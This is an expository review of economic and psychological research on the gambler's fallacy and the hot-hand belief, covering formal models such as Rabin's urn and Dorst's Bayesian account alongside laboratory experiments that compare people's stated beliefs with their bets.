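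The urn also shows how the gambler's fallacy can produce a hot-hand belief. Suppose that equal numbers of financial analysts are bad, average and good, and succeed in one, two or three years out of four. If the years are independent, an analyst who has just had two successful years has a 9/14 chance, or 64 per cent, of being good. Someone who imagines a four-ball urn for each analyst puts the chance at 75 per cent. They think an average analyst would have two successful years running only one time in six, when the true figure is one in four, so they too readily attribute the run to talent. They then put the chance of a third successful year at 69 per cent instead of 64.

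Rabin describes the gambler's fallacy as a "nearly tautological implication of the model", which seems fair. The urn model quantifies the mistake and derives its consequences, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think of coin flips as draws from an urn.

The person in this model does not believe that the tosses are independent. In a footnote, Rabin offers a milder reading, in which people fully understand independent processes but underestimate how common they are. Such a person could define independence correctly and still think that a roulette wheel works like a pack of cards. An investigator would have to ask about the wheel itself to discover this.

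Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler’s and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, replaced the urn with a rule that needs no refills. Their agent expects the next piece of luck to be, on average,

−α × (latest luck + δ × the luck before that + δ² × the luck before that + …)

where α is the strength of the expected reversal and δ determines how slowly older results stop mattering. Take α as 0.2 and δ as 0.5, and a fund manager whose luck has been one point above average three years running. The agent expects next year's luck to be 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.35 points, below average. The right answer is zero.

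Sequences that people make up to look like coin tosses roughly follow this pattern. Using data from Rapoport and Budescu, Rabin and Vayanos estimate that changing the latest toss from heads to tails raised the chance that the next invented toss would be heads by about 20 percentage points. The same change to the toss before it raised the chance by 12 points, and to the one before that by 9. In their model, Rabin and Vayanos assume that the agent is fully rational except for a belief in reversals that no amount of evidence can remove, so the agent never learns that the tosses are independent.

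### Waiting for HHHT and HHHH

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren proposed in 2009 that the feeling that tails is due might reflect something true about coins. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017) explain in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?* that, on average, HHHT takes fewer tosses of a fair coin to appear than HHHH. The average wait is 16 tosses for HHHT and 30 for HHHH.

Both figures build on the average wait for three heads in a row, which is 14 tosses. Once HHH has appeared, someone waiting for HHHT needs only a tail. If the next toss is a head instead, the last three tosses are still HHH, so nothing is lost. A tail takes two tosses on average, and 14 + 2 = 16. Someone waiting for HHHH tosses once more and finishes half the time. The other half of the time, a tail wipes out the run and they have to start again from nothing. If W is their average wait, then

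W = 14 + 1 + ½W

and W = 30. (The 14 comes from the same reasoning. One head takes two tosses on average, two in a row take 2 × (2 + 1) = 6, and three take 2 × (6 + 1) = 14.)

In 20 tosses of a fair coin, HHHT appears at least once about 75 per cent of the time and HHHH about 48 per cent. An even-money bet that HHHT will appear is therefore favourable, while the same bet on HHHH is slightly unfavourable. Yet the toss after HHH is still as likely to be heads as tails.

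A smaller case shows how both can be true. Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, HHT appears in four (HHHT, HHTH, HHTT and THHT) and HHH in only three (HHHT, THHH and HHHH). But HHHH contains HHH twice, so each pattern occurs four times in all. Streaks can overlap, so they cluster, which leaves more sequences without any. The same happens over 20 tosses, where HHHT and HHHH each occur 17/16 times on average.

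This equality is the main difficulty for the theory. A gambler who has just seen three heads gains nothing by betting on tails, and someone who counted every HHHH and every HHHT would find them equally common in the long run. Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, objects that the theory requires people to notice whether they have seen a pattern but not how many times, and doesn't explain why they would. Farmer and colleagues accept that the average counts are equal, but argue that people can hold only short stretches of tosses in memory, and that the most common number of HHHHs in 20 tosses is zero. A typical person would then experience fewer streaks than the average. In their experiment, breaking the same 200 tosses into blocks of different lengths affected people's later ideas of randomness much as this explanation predicts.

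They also calculate that short sequences of draws from an urn without replacement look almost exactly like independent draws. If so, watching coin flips would do little to correct a person who thinks of them as draws from Rabin's urn.

The waiting-time account is the model most compatible with people knowing that tosses are independent. A person can correctly believe that HHHH is less likely than HHHT to appear in 20 tosses and that the next toss is even, yet still feel uneasy about betting on a fourth head. Farmer and colleagues argue that people who avoid streaks in made-up sequences do not necessarily hold an explicit belief in the gambler's fallacy, and that researchers should ask about the belief directly. But a person who gives up money to bet on tails is still making a mistake, because they are applying an answer about 20 tosses to a single toss.

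### Three tosses, counted two ways

The way people average their experience could also mislead them. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) proved in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* that a standard way of measuring what follows a streak is biased. The simplest example is measuring how often a head follows a head in three tosses of a fair coin.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
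|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

The last two sequences have no toss that follows a head, so they have no share to average. The average of the other six shares is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Across all the sequences, however, eight tosses follow a head, and four of them, or half, are heads. The two answers differ because the average of shares gives the single toss in HTH as much weight as the two tosses in HHH combined. Three of the four heads that follow a head are in HHH and HHT, where each toss gets half weight, compared with only one of the four tails.

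The chance that the next toss will be heads is still 1/2, although 5/12 is easy to misread as that chance. Gusfield (2015) wrote *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* to correct a New York Times article's interpretation of the result. The result matters for basketball because the classic 1985 study that dismissed the hot hand assumed that a player without one would appear to shoot equally well after hits and misses. Because of the bias, such a player should appear to do slightly worse after hits. Correcting the benchmark reversed the original finding for several of the university players in the study's controlled shooting experiment, according to *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017), so a belief in streaks can be right about shooters even though it is wrong about coins.

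The result could explain the gambler's fallacy in someone who has watched many short sequences, remembers roughly what share of the flips after a head were also heads in each, and gives every sequence equal weight. That person would conclude, even from fair coins, that tails tends to follow heads. Dorst objects that this explanation assumes people neglect sample size but doesn't account for why they do. There is evidence of this neglect. In a problem Rabin describes, Kahneman and Tversky asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Only 22 per cent correctly chose the smaller hospital, and 56 per cent expected no real difference.

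The bias generally shrinks as sequences get longer, so it should matter more to someone who plays a few spins at a time than to someone who watches a wheel all evening. Someone who has learned from it also holds a false belief. If asked for the chance of tails after a head, they should give a figure above one half, unless they have since been taught the correct answer and only the feeling that tails is due remains.

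### A rational person who is unsure about the process

Models based on a dogmatic belief in reversals or on neglect of sample size assume that people make an error. Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, argues that reasonable people with limited information would expect reversals without any such error. A person who knows only that a process has two outcomes, each occurring half the time in the long run, might consider three hypotheses. The process could be Steady, with an even chance every time, like a coin. It could be Switchy, so that a streak makes a change more likely, as when someone deals cards without putting them back or a video game raises the odds of a prize after each failure. Or it could be Sticky, so that a streak makes a continuation more likely, as with a player who gains confidence from each success.

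The person's prediction is an average of what the three hypotheses imply, weighted by their confidence in each. Dorst's shorter, online *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* works through a case. A person starts out 25 per cent confident in Switchy, 50 in Steady and 25 in Sticky. They then see ten outcomes of a random-looking kind, with five changes, four continuations and a streak of two at the end. On average, their confidence moves to about 20, 70 and 9 per cent. If Switchy now makes a change 70 per cent likely and Sticky makes it 30 per cent likely, the chance of a change is

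0.202 × 0.7 + 0.704 × 0.5 + 0.093 × 0.3 ≈ 0.52

The person thinks the process is probably Steady and still expects a change.

The lean towards expecting a change holds on average across sequences. A Sticky process soon produces long streaks, so it is easy to tell from a coin. A Switchy process tends to end its streaks before its odds move far from even, so its results look more like a coin's. Data from a Steady process therefore count against Sticky faster than against Switchy. After 50 independent outcomes, the average person in Dorst's simulations is 83 per cent confident in Steady, 14 per cent in Switchy and 3 per cent in Sticky, and puts the chance of a change at 51.4 per cent.

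The expectation that a streak will end almost disappears with enough data, but most adults don't remember individually the many coin tosses they have seen. Dorst simulated people who see 1,000 tosses and recall only the number of heads in each block of 50. After three heads in a row, they still give tails an average chance of about 54 per cent. The model also explains why people in experiments often expect short streaks to end and long ones to continue, since a long enough streak is evidence that the process is Sticky. When the simulated people remember just seven blocks, they give another head an average chance of 44.5 per cent after three heads and 57.1 per cent after eight.

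A reader of Dorst's *Bayesians commit the gambler's fallacy* on the forum LessWrong objected that none of this is a fallacy, because a person whose starting probabilities are justified is predicting as well as anyone could. Dorst more or less agreed, replying that there is little evidence that real people commit the gambler's fallacy if it is irrational by definition, and that it needn't be a fallacy if the term just means expecting changes too often. The first claim goes too far for games like roulette, where people often have good reason to think the spins are independent and would be ignoring that reason if they expected a streak to end. Still, the objection shows that whether this expectation is a fallacy depends heavily on whether the person is entitled to take Switchy seriously.

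### Small beliefs and lopsided bets

In Dorst's model, bets can also make people's beliefs look stronger than they are. In one simulation, people gave a streak an average 47.4 per cent chance of continuing, yet only 31.3 per cent of them would have predicted that it would. Most of their estimates were slightly below one half, and people who must choose between heads and tails cannot show how slight their preference is. So if two thirds of a group bet on tails, the average member may think tails is only slightly more likely than heads. Rabin and Vayanos add that they may not think tails is more likely at all, because someone who thinks the chances are even loses nothing by choosing it.

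Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that people committed the fallacy when they predicted the next outcome but not when they estimated its probability. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the predictions by sampling from the estimates, which is how Dorst's earlier model had connected the two. They concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide, not when they judge probabilities. If they are right, the models that locate the error in people's probabilities, including the urn and the three hypotheses, explain a belief that people don't have.

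That conclusion may not be right. *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results from the same data, but also found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probability estimates, with a larger effect after longer streaks. Another reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, reached a similar conclusion and found that versions of the representativeness model and of Rabin and Vayanos's model fitted both kinds of answer reasonably well. It is too early to discard the models of belief, though the gap between estimates and predictions seems real.

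### People who know that the coin is fair

According to Dorst, the model implies that anyone who expects a change after a streak either doesn't know that outcomes are independent or isn't using that knowledge, because knowing that they are independent means knowing that a change is no more likely after a streak. Someone who has the knowledge but doesn't use it is like a driver who knows that a bridge is closed and heads for it anyway.

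People who are told that a coin is fair do not always learn that its tosses are independent. They may take "fair" to mean only that heads and tails come up equally often in the long run, which is true under all three hypotheses. But an experimenter who says that every toss has an even chance, whatever came before, is saying that the process is Steady. Dorst's model predicts that someone who fully believes this will expect an even chance after any streak.

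Few people fully believe everything an experimenter says, and even a small doubt can change which bet is better. In the version of Switchy that Dorst mainly uses, the chance of tails after three heads is 74 per cent. A person who is 95 per cent sure that the coin is Steady, and gives the other 5 per cent to Switchy, should then put the chance of tails at 51.2 per cent. If a winning one-dollar bet earns a dollar on heads and 95 cents on tails, tails is the better bet whenever its chance is above 50.6 per cent, so a 5 per cent doubt is enough to justify choosing it. If tails earned only 80 cents, the doubt would have to be about 11 per cent. Someone with the smaller doubt would probably still say "about half" when asked for the chance of tails, so an investigator who wants to rule out that doubt needs either very precise answers or a larger penalty for betting on tails.

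The doubt must also give people a reason to expect the streak to end, and Dorst's reasons for distrusting games of chance mostly don't. Coins that people toss and catch land the same way up as they started about 51 per cent of the time. If the tosser leaves the coin as it landed, that slightly favours another head after a head. It favours tails only if the tosser turns the coin over first, and even then six heads in a row make tails no more likely than a single head does. A biased roulette wheel likewise favours whatever has been coming up. Slot machines can change their payout rates, but a player who knows only that has no reason to expect the rate to improve after a loss.

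In Dorst's simulations, the preference for Switchy comes from imperfectly remembered data. A clear and credible description of the coin is much better evidence, and a rational person would trust it over the memory. The argument works well for unfamiliar processes and for people who distrust what they have heard. It doesn't make it rational for a roulette player who says red has 18 chances in 37, and has no doubts about the wheel, to pay five cents extra to bet on red.

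## Laboratory experiments that compare stated beliefs with bets

In an experiment at the University of Manchester, Farmer and colleagues asked 118 students and staff how they would bet on a fair coin that had just landed heads five times in a row, and 80 per cent chose tails. They then asked whether heads was now most likely, tails was most likely, or both were equally likely. Of the people who had chosen tails, 75 per cent said that both were equally likely, which is 60 per cent of the whole sample.

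The published figures imply that about 24 of the 27 people who said tails was more likely bet on it (89 per cent). About 71 of the other 91, who rejected the fallacy, also bet on tails (78 per cent), when random choices would have given about 45. The preference for tails therefore doesn't come only from the minority who think it is due. With only 27 people in the first group, chance could easily account for the difference between the two percentages.

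Farmer and colleagues also asked everyone whether they found it counterintuitive that a run of heads does not make tails more likely, and 87 per cent said yes. The question contains the right answer and encourages people to agree, so the figure may be too high. But even if all 27 believers said yes, so did at least 76 of the other 91. Many people seem able to state that earlier flips do not affect the next one while finding this hard to accept.

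That sounds like what Risen calls acquiescence. But the bet was hypothetical, and even with real money, tails would have been no worse a bet than heads. The belief question offered "equally likely" as an answer. The paper mentions no similar option for the bet, so people with no preference apparently had to name a side, and naming tails did not contradict their stated belief.

But indifference alone would not lead 78 per cent of them to choose the same side. Perhaps, with no other reason to prefer either side, they went with the feeling that tails was due. Or perhaps they guessed at what the experimenters wanted, taking the question's mention of five heads as a hint that those heads mattered.

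The order of the questions also makes the result harder to interpret. The bet came first, so some people who knew the flips were independent may have said "tails" without thinking about that fact, and remembered it only when the next question offered "equally likely" as an answer. Asking about the belief first would have reduced this problem.

### Invented coin tosses

Before Farmer and colleagues' experiment, psychologists had mostly inferred belief in the gambler's fallacy from the sequences people invent when asked to imitate a coin. People switch between heads and tails too often, which researchers took to mean that people expect streaks to end. Farmer and colleagues could check this inference because their participants had also invented sequences. Each participant typed 200 tosses at about one a second, seeing only the most recent one. They switched about 60 per cent of the time, compared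 with about half the time for a fair coin, and they produced three of a kind followed by a change about twice as often as four of a kind.

The 27 believers and the 91 others invented similar sequences. In a Bayesian test, the switching rates were about 3.4 times as likely if the two groups did not differ as if they did. This is only mild evidence that the groups did not differ, but a person's invented sequence was clearly not a good guide to what they would say about the next toss.

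The sequences people typed were also easy to change. Everyone watched the same 200 tosses from a genuine random source, which took a little over two minutes, and then typed 200 more. One group saw the tosses in two blocks of 100, another in 20 blocks of ten and a third in 40 blocks of five, with a pause of about a second between blocks. In the first group, the switching rate fell to about one half. Before watching, this group had typed four identical outcomes in a row about 42 times for every 100 times they typed three followed by a change. Afterward, they did so 77 times. In the third group, this number rose only from about 40 to 45. The waiting-time account predicts this difference, because longer blocks give people more chance to see long streaks.

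People's judgements of which sequences looked random shifted in the same way. But Farmer and colleagues asked about bets and beliefs only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether watching real tosses changed either. After watching, most participants would still bet on tails. Other researchers have tested directly whether instructions and reminders change bets.

### Colour, confidence and stake

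In *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, the psychologists Bettina Studer, Eve Limbrick-Oldfield and Luke Clark separately measured roulette players' choice of colour, their stake and their confidence in the choice, in three experiments with about 40 university students each. The students guessed the colour of 90 spins of a computerised wheel with eight red segments, eight black ones and no zero. The screen always showed the last ten results.

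In the first experiment, the students earned 10 pence for each correct guess and lost nothing for a wrong one. In the third, they lost 10 pence for each wrong guess and earned nothing for a correct one. In both, they rated their confidence in each guess. In the second experiment, they staked between 10 and 90 pence on each guess instead of rating their confidence.

Students' choices of colour followed the gambler's fallacy in all three. With each further spin in a run of one colour, the odds of a student choosing that colour again fell by about a quarter.

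The students' confidence rose as runs got longer, but it did not reliably depend on whether they were betting with the run or against it. If the students who chose red after five blacks really thought red was likelier, we would expect them to be surer of their choice than the students who chose black. Their ratings were higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Stakes did follow the fallacy, and were highest when students bet against a long run. They also rose during losing streaks. Each further loss raised the odds of an above-average stake by about a third, while winning streaks had no reliable effect. Students' confidence did not rise as a losing streak got longer, and it was generally lower after a loss than after a win.

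Studer and colleagues therefore think that the students were chasing their losses without believing that a win was due. In their explanation, players who are behind value getting back to even more than they mind falling a little further behind. This is plausible, but the stakes and the confidence ratings came from different students, so the experiments could not show any one student raising the stake while reporting no more confidence than before.

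Confidence is also a poor substitute for a stated belief, because a student can feel sure of a guess without giving it a probability. The experiments included no direct question about independence. The wheel also had no zero, so bets of any size broke even on average, and acting on the fallacy had no expected cost. A student who bet 90 pence on red because it seemed due took a bigger risk than one who bet 10 pence, but had the same expected profit.

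Studer and colleagues also left out the 22 to 30 per cent of students in each experiment who chose the same colour, or gave the same rating or stake, on almost every spin. Someone who thinks the spins are independent and doesn't care which colour they pick might well press the same key 90 times. Leaving these students out may therefore have made the fallacy look more common than it was.

In *The Gambler's Fallacy: A Basic Inhibitory Process?*, Lyons, Weeks and Elliott (2013) compared bets with beliefs. They told 30 people that two lights would come on at random, and each person placed about 400 real five-cent bets on which would come on next. Afterwards everyone filled in a questionnaire that included seven statements about the gambler's fallacy. People with higher scores were somewhat more likely to switch sides after losing a bet, which Lyons and colleagues treat as a link between the belief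 and the behaviour.

But someone who loses a bet on the left light and switches to the right is betting on the light that has just come on, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. The correlation was also weak, at 0.35, and was statistically significant only because the test was one-sided. People mainly tended to repeat their bets. They stayed on the same side about 57 per cent of the time, and winning or losing made almost no difference.

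### A run of failed guesses

This tendency to repeat a bet may help explain why Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017), in *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that a run of outcomes produced the fallacy only when participants had also guessed wrong several times in a row. The online participants saw pictures of two dice, guessed whether the next total would be odd or even, and imagined that they were betting. The pictures followed a fixed order that included four odd or four even totals in a row.

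In one version, 86 people saw four even totals. Of the 45 who had got at least their last two guesses wrong, 42 guessed that the next total would be odd, compared with 14 of the 28 who had got one of their last two guesses right and five of the 13 who had got both right. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which someone tossed a coin in front of the participants and called out a prearranged series of results. After four heads or four tails, 38 of the 46 people with a run of failed guesses predicted a change, compared with 22 of the 36 with no run of failed or successful guesses.

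However, people's own guesses determined which group they were in. Every total was even, so anyone who guessed wrong twice had guessed odd both times. The 45 people with failed guesses were therefore already betting against the run, and nearly all of them continued, while the 13 successful guessers were already betting with it. The result might mean only that people who are committing the gambler's fallacy tend to keep committing it.

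Mossbridge and colleagues also ran versions in which the computer made each guess right or wrong, whatever the person chose. This is of limited help because the totals people saw still depended on their guesses. When the computer made four guesses in a row wrong, a person who kept guessing odd saw a run of even totals, while a person who alternated saw alternating totals. Of the 51 people who had repeated their latest guess, 38 repeated it again, which counted as the gambler's fallacy. Of the 21 who had switched, 14 switched again, which did not count as the fallacy.

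Habit can't be the whole explanation, because when the computer made the guesses right, 23 of the 39 people who had repeated a guess then switched and predicted a change. But habit combined with an ordinary expectation that runs will end would produce roughly what the researchers found, since the two favor the same answer after failed guesses and opposite answers after successful ones. Failure may also matter, but these experiments don't establish that it is necessary.

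At the end of two of the experiments, the researchers asked people whether the outcomes had felt "completely random", and between 70 and 82 per cent said yes. In the version with four even totals, 61 of the 86 people guessed odd next. At most 16 could have denied that the outcomes were random, so at least 45 people called the outcomes random and still guessed that the run would end. Some of them may think that random outcomes even themselves out, in which case their two answers are consistent. The money was also imaginary, so guessing odd cost them nothing.

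### Paying for useless predictions

*Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014) describes an experiment in which 378 students in Thailand and Singapore could lose real money by acting on patterns they thought they saw in coin tosses. To show that the coins were fair, the experimenters had the students supply them, chose a student at random to toss each one in front of everybody, and changed both the coins and the tossers during the game.

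Each student bet on five tosses and had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. Before betting, a student could pay 10 tokens, worth 20 Singapore cents, to open the envelope for that round. Students who didn't pay opened it free after the toss. The researchers varied the predictions so that about half the students would see a correct one in the first round, about half of those would see another in the second, and so on. By the last round, 23 students had seen four correct predictions in a row.

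Powdthavee and Riyanto left out 55 students who bought the first prediction, when there was no record to judge by. Among the rest, about 9 per cent of those whose first prediction had been right paid for the second, and 43 per cent of those whose first four had all been right paid for the fifth. The 43 per cent figure comes from at most 23 people, but purchases also rose steadily through the earlier rounds. Students who had seen both right and wrong predictions hardly ever paid. Most buyers followed the prediction they had bought. In the last three rounds they also staked more than students who had not paid, though the difference in the fourth round was not statistically significant.

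With the coin, by contrast, the students were about 30 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after a run of heads. They apparently expected the coin's streak to end and the envelopes' streak to continue. This fits a proposal in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* that such judgements depend on what people think is producing the outcomes. People can take a series of correct predictions as a sign that somebody knows something, but they have no reason to think that of a coin. Here too, though, backing tails after a run of heads cost the students nothing. Only their purchases cost them money, and those reflect a hot-hand belief.

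It is also doubtful that the buyers knew the predictions were worthless. Powdthavee and Riyanto infer that they did from the precautions taken with the coins and from the students' refusal to buy in the first round. But a student who thought a prediction might be worth five tokens would also have refused to pay ten. The researchers asked for reasons only afterwards, and only in Singapore, where students who had received only correct predictions gave answers such as "The past predictions were correct". Those students seem to have come to believe that the predictions had value, in which case buying them was consistent with their beliefs.

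Changing their minds may not even have been unreasonable. Suppose a student begins with a 1 per cent suspicion that the experimenters have a trick for making every prediction right. Without a trick, four correct predictions have a chance of 1 in 16. After seeing them, the student should put the chance of a trick at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16) ≈ 0.14

A bet that follows the fifth prediction then has an expected profit of about 14 per cent of the stake. This profit exceeds the price of the envelope if the student stakes more than about 72 tokens, and students in Singapore started with 300 tokens.

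The predictions did involve a trick, which the magician Derren Brown had used on British television to give one person six winning horses in a row. Different people receive different predictions, so somebody is bound to see a perfect record. A student who suspected a trick was therefore right, but the next prediction was still useless.

### Are better reasoners less prone to it?

Powdthavee and Riyanto also gave the students a probability test and paid them for correct answers. The effect of a streak of correct predictions in the envelopes did not differ significantly between high and low scorers.

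In *The Gambler's Fallacy Is Associated with Weak Affective Decision Making*, Xue, He and colleagues (2012) studied a large sample of college students. Students with stronger cognitive abilities, such as intelligence and control of attention and thought, followed the gambler's fallacy more in their guesses. So did students who were worse at affective decision making, which roughly means using emotional reactions to guide choices.

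This is some evidence against the idea that people expect a reversal because their reasoning is too weak to overrule a quick intuition. Perhaps able students look harder for a pattern, or keep better track of earlier results, which can only influence people who remember them. We can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right, or what the students would have said about the odds, so we don't know whether they were acting against their own beliefs.

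The finding may not extend to beliefs about gambling. *Gambling-Specific Cognitions Are Not Associated With Either Abstract or Probabilistic Reasoning* found no link between these beliefs and reasoning ability among people with and without gambling disorder. Both results could be right, because a person's guesses in a card game are different from their opinions about gambling.

### Paid estimates

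Benjamin and colleagues paid people to estimate probabilities, first 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and then 308 students at Berkeley. They told the students that a computer had simulated a million sets of ten flips of a fair coin. They asked, for example, what percentage of the sets that began with three heads also had heads on the fourth flip. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a prize.

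The students' average answer was 45 per cent after one head and fell steadily to 35 per cent after nine. But the median answer was 50 per cent after every streak, and 44 per cent of the students answered 50 per cent every time. Among the 171 who did not, two thirds never gave an answer above 50 per cent, and nobody consistently erred the other way. The average of 35 per cent therefore combines a large group who were right with a slightly larger group whose errors mostly followed the gambler's fallacy.

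The Berkeley result is stronger evidence of false belief than Farmer and colleagues found in Manchester, where only 23 per cent said tails was more likely. Both teams told participants that the coin was fair. One reason for the difference may be that the Manchester question listed "equally likely" among the answers, while the Berkeley students had to think of a number themselves.

The wrong answers don't seem to come from a reasonable suspicion about the coin. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people for the chance of heads on a randomly chosen flip from a set, given that five other randomly chosen flips from it had all been heads. The average answer was 37 per cent, almost the same as after five heads in a row. It was similar even when each set contained a million flips, so that the chosen flips were usually very far apart. They argue that no consistent set of beliefs about the coin could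 produce these answers. Dorst's rational person, who is unsure whether a process is Steady, Switchy or Sticky, would therefore not give them.

The same people also bet on which of two sequences had occurred more often. These bets gave weaker evidence of the gambler's fallacy, which Benjamin and colleagues call suggestive but not statistically significant. This is the reverse of the Manchester result, in which far more people bet on tails than said tails was more likely. But the incentives were weak in both of Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, and comparing two whole sequences is less natural than betting on the next toss.

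### Estimates and bets from the same people

Bradley (2024) adapted this method in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* to compare estimates and bets more closely. In each of 60 rounds, 201 participants recruited online saw 14 simulated tosses of a fair coin and answered a question about the fifteenth. In half the rounds they bet on heads or tails, and in the other half they estimated how often heads would come next among all sequences that began the same way. Bradley told them how the computer had produced the tosses and paid them for both kinds of answer.

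The bets had slightly unequal payoffs, which varied from one question to the next. A correct bet on heads might pay 53 units and a correct bet on tails 47. Anyone who thought the two sides equally likely should have chosen the side that paid more.

People's bets followed the gambler's fallacy. When the earlier tosses appeared as a string of letters, each extra head among the last four made people about five percentage points less likely to bet on heads. But their estimates of the frequency of heads leaned towards the hot-hand belief, rising by about 1.6 points for each extra head among the middle four tosses.

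Bradley concludes that people seem to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, one favouring heads and the other tails. That is a little too strong, because the two effects come mainly from different parts of the sequence. The latest tosses changed people's bets but only weakly affected their estimates. Still, bets and estimates clearly differed, as Xiang, Dorst and Gershman also found.

Betting on the worse side lowered the expected payment by at most five units, or about a sixth of a US cent. Even so, moving the payoffs one unit in favour of heads raised the chance of a bet on heads by about five percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra recent head. By this measure, the average effect of a recent head was worth about a thirtieth of a cent. People might act on such a weak feeling when a mistake costs a fraction of a cent but ignore it when a mistake costs a dollar.

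### Which experiments could contain a clear case

The experiments differ in how many of the conditions for a clear case they could have met.

| Experiment | Belief and bet from the same person? | At the same time? | About the same game? | Did following the gambler's fallacy cost money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with the bet first | Yes | No |
| Studer and colleagues | No, only confidence or a stake | – | – | No |
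| Lyons and colleagues | Yes | No, the questionnaire came afterwards | No, it asked about gambling in general | No |
| Mossbridge and colleagues | Partly, through a question about randomness | No, the question came at the end | Yes | No |
| Powdthavee and Riyanto | Partly, through reasons given in Singapore | No, the reasons came afterwards | Yes | No, though the hot-hand belief did |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Yes | In the same session | Yes | Yes, slightly |
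| Bradley | Yes | In the same session, in separate blocks | Yes | Yes, by a fraction of a cent |

Only the last two designs come close to meeting every condition, and their main results are group averages. But Bradley also reports some individual results. About a fifth of the participants, or 40 people, estimated 50 per cent every time, and only 18 people gave the best answer to every question, including the bets. So roughly 22 people consistently said heads and tails were equally likely yet chose the worse-paying side at least once.

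These 22 are the best candidates for a clear case in any of the experiments. But each made 30 bets, and participants took only about four seconds over each bet, so a single bad choice could easily be a slip. A slip should be as likely to favour a streak as to oppose it. If most of the bad choices were bets against a recent streak, at least some of these people were probably following the gambler's fallacy at a cost while giving the right odds. Bradley does not report whether the bad choices were bets for or against streaks.

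## Experiments that teach, remind or reframe

Trying to change people's bets is one way to find out why some, like the 22 in Bradley's experiment, bet against their own stated odds. Teaching should help those who don't understand independence, and a reminder at the right moment should help those who forget it. But someone who has the right answer in mind and follows the intuition anyway might still bet on tails after both.

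When a lesson fails to change people's gambling, the result is hard to interpret. They may be acting against what they have learned, or their gambling may never have depended on the mistaken belief. If someone buys a lottery ticket every week for the fun of imagining a win, a probability course won't give them a reason to stop.

### A warning before the game

Beach and Swensson (1967), in *Instructions about randomness and run dependency in two-choice learning*, tested whether instructions could stop people from relying on runs. As later writers usually describe the experiment, one group was told about randomness and the gambler's fallacy, and advised to ignore runs, before guessing which of two outcomes would come next. Another group guessed without these instructions. Runs influenced both groups' guesses to a similar extent.

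When people commit the fallacy despite a warning, that counts against the idea that they do so only because nobody has told them about it. But participants who doubted the warning would still expect runs to end, and their guesses would match their beliefs. If the two outcomes were equally likely, ignoring the advice also didn't reduce their chance of guessing correctly.

### A term of casino mathematics

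Williams and Connolly (2006), in *Does learning about the mathematics of gambling change gambling behavior*, checked whether students had absorbed their lessons. Connolly taught introductory statistics to 198 students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada and devoted half of the ten probability lectures to gambling. The students also got hands-on experience of roulette, craps or blackjack in four lab sessions, and Williams gave a lecture on the fallacies behind problem gambling. For comparison, 134 students took the ordinary statistics course and 138 took history or sociology.

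Six months after the course, Connolly's students were still better at calculating gambling odds and recognising fallacies than they had been at the start. But the share who had gambled in the previous six months had hardly changed, going from 74.2 per cent before the course to 73.8 per cent. The course had no significant effect on the time or money they spent on gambling either, and the students who learned most did not cut down more than the others.

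The course was not a strong test of whether knowledge changes behaviour, because the students had little spending to cut. Their median at the start was $1 in six months, which even a student who understood the lottery perfectly could reasonably go on spending. The 40 problem gamblers across the three groups had more reason to stop and showed no significant change, but 40 is a small number. Williams and Connolly also couldn't assign students to courses at random, and students interested in gambling began to choose Connolly's. This is less of a worry because the results were the same when the researchers counted only his first class.

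For the gambler's fallacy, a bigger problem is that the questionnaire measured how much students gambled but not how they bet. A student who used to bet on red after a run of black might have learned to stop doing so and still gambled the same amount. The questionnaire would then have shown no change in behaviour, even though the student had overcome the fallacy.

The students on the ordinary statistics course improved neither at gambling odds nor at recognising fallacies. They had spent a term on probability, but apparently nobody had shown them how it applied to casinos. Smith and Giroux describe similar findings from Quebec in *L'illusion de contrôle liée au jeu auprès d'universitaires*. In one experiment, two groups of 30 students with different mathematical abilities reported about the same number of erroneous beliefs when they played heads-or-tails and roulette. In another, 30 students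 from mathematical programmes had more erroneous perceptions than 30 from social or artistic ones, and played for longer.

Smith and Giroux suggest that some of these students misapply regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. After four reds, they may think black is needed to bring the average back. If so, knowing a little statistics can make the fallacy seem justified. But the groups were small and the students had chosen their own degrees, so their mathematical training may not explain the difference.

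### Simulations and online lessons

In *Can an Accelerated Gambling Simulation Reduce Persistence on a Gambling Task* (2017), the psychologists James Broussard and Edelgard Wulfert compared an explanation with a demonstration. They randomly assigned 90 college students to a handout about slot-machine probabilities, an unrelated handout, or a simulation that speeds up play to show its long-term results. The students then played a five-cent slot machine loaded with 30 credits and could stop whenever they liked. Both the simulation and the handout about probabilities lowered students' estimates of the chance of winning. Only the simulation group played significantly fewer spins than the group with the unrelated handout.

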